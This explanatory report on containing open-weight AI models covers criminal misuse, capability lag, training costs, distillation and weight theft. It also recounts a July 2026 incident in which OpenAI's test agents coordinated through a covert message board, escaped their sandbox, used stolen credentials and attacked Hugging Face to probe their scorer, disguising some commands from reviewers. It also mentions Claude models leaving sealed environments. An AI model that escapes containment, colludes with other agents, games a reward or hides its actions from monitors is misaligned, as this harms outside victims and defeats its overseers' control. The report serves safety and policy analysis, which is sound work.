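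Defenders also use open models without modifying them. In July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI's agents, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help with exploits, which is a fault if the user is a criminal but may be an advantage to a company that urgently needs to analyse an attack.

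### Recorded harm

#### Cybercrime

Criminals discuss and sell uncensored models. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved such models. Most advertised services such as WormGPT, and in the rest experienced users taught others to build substitutes. Garcia and colleagues found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators on GitHub that used uncensored models. These findings are signs of supply and interest, but they don't establish that anyone used the tools against a victim.

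There is evidence of actual attacks involving open models in general. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but said that DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and users can customise them. The groups might have increased their attacks without AI, and customising a model doesn't necessarily mean removing its refusals. Hackers may not need to remove them if they can split a job into routine tasks that look harmless.

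#### Extremism

Tech Against Terrorism records incidents in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The record covers AI tools of every kind, not only altered models, and a link to a death does not mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

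#### Sexual abuse and deepfakes

Some users of erotic role-play services create characters that represent children. Lin and colleagues describe one such service, which ran on renamed uncensored models and had over 14,000 active users. The service banned role-play involving child sexual abuse and began removing it, but users evaded the rules, for example by having an adult character play a child.

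Both counts covered only language models, so they leave out altered image models, where the evidence of harm is strongest. Casper and colleagues note that people now use these models to make synthetic images of child sexual abuse. An image model adapted to reproduce a real person's face can also make sexual pictures of that person without consent.

Longpre and colleagues found that image generators of the same type as Stable Diffusion, an open model released in 2022, rose from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in about a year, as communities formed to adapt them. Most of what people make with such models is presumably harmless.

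Harm from image models is also easier to document than harm from language models. In many countries a synthetic image of child sexual abuse is illegal in itself, and investigators can find the image without finding the computer that produced it. A phishing email or malicious code rarely contains comparable evidence of where it came from.

### The missing GLM-5.3 attacks

A week after Fasano and colleagues published their warning about GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who promotes investment in open models, responded in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (6 October 2026). More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

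Lambert's observation counts against anyone who predicted an immediate wave of attacks. How much it says about a smaller number depends on how often investigators manage to identify the model behind an attack and then publish the result. If the chance of that is $q$ for each attack, and the cases are independent, the chance of hearing nothing after $n$ attacks is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose that investigators publicly name the model used in a serious attack within a month in 2 per cent of cases. This figure is invented, but a low one is realistic. The chance that no model would be named within a month of any attack would then be 67 per cent for 20 attacks and less than 2 per cent for 200.

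The value of $q$ is probably low. When a criminal uses a closed model, the provider can search its records and publish what it finds. No provider has such records when the criminal runs a private copy, and the commands a victim sees arriving on a network look much the same whichever model wrote them. Public records of AI misuse therefore probably overrepresent closed models.

A ransomware attack on a group of British schools in September 2026 shows how little investigators may be able to learn about an attacker's use of AI. In *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026), written for the security company Bitdefender, the main evidence of AI is the attacker's timing. When a command failed, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds later, whether changing one detail or rewriting the whole command. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new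 task, which suggests that a human chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

Baciu's team had no access to the attacker's computer, so they could not tell which model the attacker had used, whether it ran locally, or even whether a person was copying its commands across by hand. The attack used almost only ordinary Windows tools and well-known public ones. Baciu published his findings on 3 November, about seven weeks after the activity he describes. With a similar delay, an attack in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release would not yet have been public when Lambert wrote his post.

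Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He described a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October", followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He did not think the theft was a good indicator, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. His best guess about the disclosures was that more people were working behind the scenes to find and patch flaws. Defenders can cause such a surge as easily as attackers can, and it is not possible to tell from a published flaw alone which model, if any, helped to find it.

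## Why is the spread hard to stop or reverse?

If investigators did trace an attack to GLM-5.3, Z.ai could do little about the copies already on other people's computers.

### No recall and no records

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version, and customers did not have to do anything because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading this model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and that OpenAI could not have reversed this release in the same way.

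Casper and colleagues accept that taking a model down can make it much less accessible, since many people will not look further than the official page. But the people who most want a withdrawn model are also the most likely to find one of the accounts that redistribute copies.

A developer has no records of misuse from private copies of its model, so when it decides whether to publish the next one, it has little evidence about what people did with the last.

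The same permanence benefits honest users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a downloaded model is a dependable base because no provider can change or retire it. A hospital that has spent months checking a model can be sure that it will be the same model next year. For much the same reason, the institute also calls the release of a dangerous open model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

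### One willing developer is enough

A developer can keep its own weights private, but it cannot stop a rival from publishing something equivalent. Suppose that $n$ developers have each built a model with some dangerous capability, and that each has a probability $p$ of releasing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one releases is

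$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 20 developers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of releasing a capability, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. The capability will probably get out even though each developer is very likely to be cautious. To bring the overall chance down to 10 per cent, each developer's chance would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

Real developers do not decide independently, though. Suppose the political climate is permissive half the time, when each developer has a 10 per cent chance of releasing, and hostile the other half, when nobody releases anything. Each developer's average chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one release falls to 44 per cent because the releases bunch together in the permissive periods. If all 20 always made the same choice, it would be only 5 per cent. Something like this could happen in China, where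 four of the main publishers of open weights are based. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions reports that Beijing was considering export controls on such models, which would affect all four companies at once.

Treating the developers as interchangeable is probably the bigger simplification, since some have more reason to publish than others. Z.ai's director of product told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that Chinese companies publish weights to contribute to research and win acceptance abroad, and that being open was necessary "right now for people to use our models". If one company has a 90 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of the 20 will publish is at least 90 per cent, however cautious the others are.

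#### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions would not solve this problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of agents who all want only the common good, where each can take a step that affects all the others. They showed that if each agent acts on her own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone. They call this the **unilateralist's curse**.

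Harmful models can be released because developers misjudge the consequences, and the one who errs furthest in favour of publishing is the one who publishes. In an invented example, publishing a certain model would do one unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate of its value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly conclude that publishing is beneficial 16 per cent of the time. At least one developer would make that mistake 58 per cent of the time in a group of five, and 97 per cent of the time in a group of 20. Shared test results would help only if they made the estimates more accurate or the errors less independent. Commercial motives, which Bostrom and colleagues set aside, would make the problem worse.

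An entry on the EA Forum (2022) gives other examples, such as leaking information about weapons, one country using geoengineering against climate change, and introducing rabbits to Australia. It suggests that group members decide together, or at least consult or defer to one another before acting. Bostrom and colleagues similarly propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone.

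*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, disputes the principle and points out that they concede the historical record does not support it. Having more developers also makes a beneficial model more likely to be published. If publishing the model in the example were worth one unit of benefit, a lone developer would wrongly hold back 16 per cent of the time, but 20 developers would almost never all do so. How much caution makes sense therefore depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it next month, but one that wrongly publishes it cannot take it back.

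### How soon open models catch up

Judging by the record so far, even if every leading laboratory kept its best model closed, someone else would publish an open model of similar ability within a year, and often within about six months.

AISI measured this **capability lag** for hacking and found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far here as Claude Opus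 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

The American institute CAISI tested the same model that July and reached similar conclusions. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

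Other estimates differ more. The research group Epoch AI combined many tests into one index and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary dated 16 October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, although CAISI had said about four in September. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 tests and separated the public ones from those whose questions are secret.

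| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, early 2026 | Many subjects | 4 on average |
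| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | Private tests | 8–10 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin, at the 5 per cent level. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months instead of four. Private tests give longer lags, probably because developers of open models tune their models more heavily to public tests. CAISI saw signs of this with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

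Release dates distort the comparison too. In an August 2026 post on GLM-5.3, Lambert guesses that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Chinese developers can spend those months improving their scores, so the lag between releases understates how far behind the open developers are in building such models. But release dates are arguably the better measure for containment, because outsiders cannot download a model that is still in testing, and defenders generally cannot use one either.

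#### What a month is worth

A lag in months is also a poor guide to how much weaker the open models are, because the pace of progress changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, on which GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The best models improved by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and about 0.69 units a year afterwards. A six-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 0.18 units at the earlier rate and 0.34 at the later one. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz's median guess was that Moonshot's model was six months behind, a shorter lag than before, and he added that "the months are denser now".

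When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the model was much worse at hacking than the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The owners of such networks therefore face a risk from Kimi K3, even though a closed model would succeed more often.

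AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before the same abilities become available without safeguards. In July the institute warned that open models might not match the latest jump in closed models' hacking ability on the old schedule. GLM-5.3 matched one of those closed models on Anthropic's browser test within about five months.

### Falling costs

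Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, which makes it cheaper to catch up. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast by modelling a model's ability $C$ as

$$C = k\log F + b,$$

where $F$ is the number of calculations used in training, $k$ is how much ability extra computing buys, and $b$ rises as training methods improve. To estimate $k$, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of

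$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

If that rate held and computing prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $1.7 million in a year and about $46,000 in three years ($10 million divided by $6^3$). A small business or a determined criminal group can afford $46,000, whereas few companies can spend $10 million on one training run.

The rate may well not hold. The estimate depends heavily on $k$, and the three Llama families give annual factors from 1 to 50. After three years, the run would still cost $10 million at a factor of 1, and an implausible $80 at a factor of 50. The estimate also covers only the final training run, while a newcomer has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments too.

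Small developers may benefit less than large ones from better training methods. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for training runs of every size, because they had too little data to test this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption on small language models and found that the most important improvement, the transformer, gave a larger efficiency gain in larger training runs. The transformer, which nearly all current language models use, needed 7.9 times less computing than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. An earlier study had credited better methods with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They conclude that progress in methods has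 helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

Costs could also fall faster than sixfold a year for developers who are only catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the cheapest models to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025, and finds annual efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Because the estimates differ so much, the $46,000 figure is best taken as an illustration of how quickly a steady rate compounds.

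A newcomer can also avoid most of the cost by starting from someone else's published model. According to Lambert, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 this way from its own GLM-5.2, with much more of the later stages of training and no new pretraining. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights could have attempted the same, though few have Z.ai's skill.

As costs fall, more organisations can afford to build a given capability, so $n$ in the earlier formula rises. With 60 developers instead of 20, each one's chance of releasing would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent to keep the overall chance of a release at 64 per cent.

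### Distillation and theft

A capability can spread even if every developer that has it decides not to release the weights. In **distillation**, someone sends a large number of requests to a strong model and fine-tunes another model to reproduce its answers. This requires an account with the provider but no access to the strong model's weights. The new model runs without the provider's filters and monitoring, and its makers can leave refusals out of the training data.

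In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were an option. Uren reports that others doubted that distillation explained the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3, including Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball's doubts are somewhat more credible because his employer would benefit if distillation fully explained the model's quality. Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled".

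Lambert thinks distillation is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. A growing part of training is practice in simulated environments, and copying another model's answers does not provide those environments or the computers to run them. But he mentions research showing simple ways to extract the private reasoning of closed models, which laboratories could use at scale, and he is puzzled that American companies have not blocked these methods. Distillation probably shortens the lag without removing it, since laboratories cannot copy a stronger model until it is in use.

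Stealing the weights would remove the lag altogether. Lambert guesses that the leading closed models of early 2026 had 3 to 5 trillion weights. At two bytes each, four trillion weights would fill about 8 terabytes and take about 18 hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. An alert security team might notice a transfer of that size, but thieves could compress the file or send it slowly in pieces. The thief could also be an insider. The first LLaMA weights reached public websites in 2023 without a break-in, because Meta had given them to researchers. Uren recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models hacked the company's infrastructure to get out of a test environment, so a skilled attacker could evidently get through a leading laboratory's internal defences.

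A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret. The developer would still have seriously lost control of the model, but few people would have access to it. If a criminal or an activist stole a model and posted it online, the result would be the same as a deliberate release, except that the developer would have had no chance to test the model for release or remove dangerous knowledge first.

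### The cost of running the largest models

Anyone can download the weights of a very large model, but few people can run it. Lambert thinks critics of open models overlook this. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, he concluded that a model of that class would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion weights. Running it would take roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. It would also need good software to connect it to its tools, which published weights do not include.

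Hardware limits who can run the largest models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. At one byte per weight, just holding the file would take 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That rules out nearly all of the hobbyists who run small uncensored models on their laptops.

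A cost of $10,000 a day, or $300,000 a month, does not rule out organised criminals. Scattered Spider, a hacking group whose leading members were mostly teenagers or in their early twenties, has collected more than $100 million in ransoms, according to US Justice Department figures that Uren cites. An attacker also doesn't need a whole cluster of chips full time. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Renting chips means a hosting company can again monitor the account, but a criminal can choose a host that doesn't.

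The hardware needed for a given ability is also shrinking. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3, and beats it on many tests. At one byte per weight, it would fit in the memory of ten H100s with some left over. Lambert himself wrote in August that models with strong hacking abilities were getting smaller and easier to modify and run, possibly without safeguards. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the general ability of the best models of any kind within a year.

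## How does this differ from an alignment failure in one laboratory's model?

An **alignment failure** occurs when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. By contrast, if someone downloads GLM-5.3 and retrains it to help with ransomware, the model may do exactly what its new trainer wants. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses "crisis of control" to cover both malicious people who get hold of dangerous AI and models that deceive their makers or go rogue. Both problems can lead to the same kind of damage, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

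| | Alignment failure in one laboratory's model | Misuse of an altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harmful aim comes from | Training, without anyone choosing it | The person who instructs or retrains the model |
| Who can notice it | The developer, from its records, or a victim | The person running the copy, or a victim |
| Who can correct it | The developer | Whoever runs each copy |
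| Where the correction must hold | Wherever the developer keeps or runs the model | On every computer with a capable copy |
| What would count as a solution | The model reliably does what its developer intends | Harm stays tolerable although some people train models to cause it |

### Why a perfect alignment method would not be enough

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. On that definition, there is a short argument that progress in alignment cannot solve the containment problem:

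1. An alignment method makes a model follow the aims that its trainer chose.
2. Anyone with the weights can become the trainer.
3. So even a perfect method prevents only accidents. It does not bind a malicious trainer, and it may serve that person well.

In symbols, let $T(\theta, g)$ be the weights that result from applying the method to a model with weights $\theta$ and an aim $g$. The method is perfect if the resulting model pursues $g$, whatever $\theta$ and $g$ are. A careful developer publishes $\theta_D = T(\theta, g_D)$. Someone with a different aim then computes

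$$T(\theta_D, g_M),$$

and the new model pursues $g_M$ just as faithfully. Nothing in the formula depends on who runs the training.

Today's methods fall well short of premise 1, which hinders criminals too. Training a model on a narrow malicious task can make it hostile to everyone, including its owner, and GLM-5.3 did not follow an explicit instruction in Irregular's tests. Better alignment methods would remove these obstacles. For example, if an attack takes 20 steps and a model does what its user wants at each step with probability 0.95, the whole attack succeeds 36 per cent of the time ($0.95^{20}$). At 0.999 per step, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

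Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a model has good values and doesn't just obey. This broader meaning doesn't change much, because somebody still has to train those values in, and the next owner can try to train them out.

Premise 2 is most likely to hold when the person retraining the model only wants to remove refusals. Most people could not teach a very large model new skills, but they don't need to if one competent person retrains it and posts the result.

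A developer might also build a model that resists retraining, which would make premise 2 false because $T$ would no longer work on every $\theta$. Nobody has done this reliably. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, finds no evidence that new approaches to training will withstand retraining attacks. A model that resisted all retraining would also resist its developer's repairs, so any fault present at release would be permanent. The developer could keep a retrainable copy for its own use and publish only the resistant one, but then honest users could not adapt the model either.

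Guest and colleagues call this the **bad principal problem**: if the party a system is aligned with wants to misuse it, more alignment does more harm. They mention an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. A tester who played an anti-AI radical got suggestions for assassinating named leaders in the field. OpenAI never planned to release that version.

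Alignment work still has value. A closed model that is well aligned with its developer refuses customers' requests that the developer would not want it to fulfil, and those customers cannot retrain it. Guest and colleagues expect alignment work to be highly beneficial overall, provided other measures keep the most powerful systems away from malicious owners.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

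The best-documented alignment failure so far began in July 2026, during a routine test of OpenAI's models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models ran in isolated environments, without the filters that protect OpenAI's commercial services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have no solution. The company had trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent.

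On 8 July, agents (running copies of a model that can take actions on a computer) found that they could leave notes for one another in a service meant only to supply them with software. The evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some assigned tasks to others. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws and found exposed login credentials. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that had compromised parts of the company's production systems by 13 July.

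Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that they did it mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, although early accounts said they wanted to steal the answers. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

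Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong, and a few of these refused to take part. One that hesitated went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI had wanted to measure skill at hacking, but its training had also rewarded some ways of cheating. When the company reviewed the records of one training run, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run.

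#### Discovery

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that it detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but not which model ran them.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the intrusion by comparing its records with Hugging Face's.

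A company's ability to notice failures in its own model evidently helps little if it isn't monitoring the model. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tests hacking ability at Meta, told ChinaTalk that basic, well-known precautions would have stopped the incident.

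#### What the owner could do afterwards

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act on the whole problem. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 23 July reported that it had shut down the research model and its relatives and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that was still in use, so even inside one company the correction had to cover more places than the company first realised.

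OpenAI also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. It is changing its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them.

Outsiders could check OpenAI's account because the company had kept records. METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The evidence was imperfect because agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. Still, the transcripts showed that the agents were targeting the scorer.

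The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models had also left supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, in cases going back to April. Anthropic could search for these cases only because it had kept records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants every AI company to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

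### The same attack from a private copy

If the July attack had come from a criminal running an altered open-weight model on rented or private hardware, Hugging Face could still have taken the same steps on its own systems. It closed the flaws the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials before it knew whose model was responsible.

Most of OpenAI's steps have no equivalent in the criminal's case. The criminal would have records of the attack but no reason to compare them with the victim's. Only the criminal could stop the agents at once, unless a hosting company cut off the rented machines or the police found the computer. If the original developer restricted access to its weights or published a better-behaved version, the criminal's copy would stay as it was, and the criminal would see no fault in it to correct.

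If an honest small company's agent, built on an open model, strayed from its task and attacked somebody, the company would want to stop it and could do so. It might have kept logs, and it would probably install a corrected version if it heard of one. But it would lack OpenAI's security staff, monitors and view of 1,200 agents at once, and each company whose agent had the same fault would have to discover it separately.

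OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns that people may use them deliberately. Saxe said that if he worked at the US National Security Agency, he would be interested in retraining GLM-5.3 for its own hacking operations. He thinks states with weaker hacking programmes may gain the most, because they have fewer skilled people.

### Where the two problems meet

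A model can be both open and misaligned. Developers of open models also train them on automatically scored tasks, which can reward cheating, as it did in OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had published its research prototype in June, anyone who downloaded it would have had a copy with the habits that led to the break-in, and the company could not have cut off access to those copies in July.

Many users of open models will also take fewer precautions than a laboratory does. OpenAI later found that the prototype's rate of attacks on surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and supporting software. People who download a model get none of those protections with it, and some will not know they need any.

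Careless retraining can create a fault that the original model did not have, because training on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes a model broadly misaligned. A malicious user can also experience an alignment failure. For example, a criminal might set agents to rob one company and find that they have attacked 20 others, without knowing how to stop them.

**Loss of control** means that a system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it and they cannot stop or redirect it. Researchers mostly study this as a danger inside laboratories, but it could start with any capable copy of a model. When a model is widely distributed, there may be nobody who both wants to stop such a copy and is able to.

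### The argument that nobody has a plan

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, posted on LessWrong in early 2025, sets out this worry at length. The post supports open-source software in general and does not call for a ban. It observes that nearly all research on keeping control of AI assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take at least basic precautions. People who build agents on open models may not want to keep control, and no technical safeguard forces them to.

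In August 2024 the author asked several leading researchers about this, and most were much less worried about open models than about laboratories. They expected closed models to stay well ahead, so a laboratory would encounter any dangerous behaviour first and the world would have time to stop the release of open models with the same abilities.

The post gives four reasons to doubt this expectation. Laboratories might not report what they find, since even Anthropic's policy at the time promised only summaries about models it had already deployed. Researchers had no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning. A single developer that kept publishing would undo everyone else's restraint. Governments had not committed to act, and would have less than a year to agree on worldwide rules before open models caught up.

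The events of 2026 support some of these points better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic did report serious incidents, and OpenAI published a long technical account of its own, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", so the lack of an agreed standard did not prevent alarm. The third point looks strongest, because the warning evidently did not stop the release of capable open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 six days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Neither company's model was involved in the attack, and each company may have judged its own release safe.

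#### Replies in the comments

One commenter, who studies how developers can reduce the risk from misaligned models, replied that such work assumes a developer who wants to use it, but doesn't assume that every developer will. He also thought the world would be safer if the more powerful developers controlled their models, even while others ran misaligned ones, because the controlled models could defend against the rest and compete with them for resources and research.

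Another commenter replied that a weak group with published weights would still lack the computers to run many copies of the model. The July attack partly supports this. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, mostly to study what a fraction of the agents had done. Few hobbyists could run an attack on that scale, though a state could. A third commenter objected that someone who wants instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors needs very little computing.

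Another proposal was a red line: developers should stop publishing models before the models can copy themselves to new computers, survive there and adapt without human help. But a model's abilities can grow after its release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and by February 2025 people could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, with about 1,000 examples, which had not been possible at release. A model could therefore pass the test when it is released and cross the line a year later, when its weights are already widely distributed. The commenter who raised this problem wanted limits based on the computing used in training, which does not change afterwards. Another replied that any such limit strict enough to matter would come too late for Llama 3.

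#### How much a lead is worth

The February 2026 post takes up the subject again and quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought a minor laboratory might publish a model in 2028 equivalent to the best one of February 2027. He expected that by then governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences" able to discover a terrorist group working on a bioweapon, or at least to limit the damage.

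The post answers that this defence amounts to worldwide surveillance of AI users, which few leaders in the field advocate and no country could impose alone. It also gives reasons to doubt that closed models are far enough ahead. Kokotajlo allowed for a lag of about a year or more, but most recent estimates are shorter. A few months might be enough if progress is very fast, but the plan then depends on progress being fast in the right places.

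Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, takes a calmer view of the same lead. It accepts that nobody can permanently align an open model, but argues that if the best closed models were aligned and about six months ahead, they could warn people and help them prepare. That is a big condition, since the post also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and an unaligned closed model would offer poor protection against an unaligned open one. Alignment research could therefore help with containment indirectly, by providing closed models that people can trust to help defend them, even though it cannot constrain someone who trains an open model for malicious purposes.

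### Aligned AI in many hands

Those defenders need not all belong to a few laboratories. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety would come from "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company makes its money from open models, but it had also just used one to investigate the attack. It first tried leading closed models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The company says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

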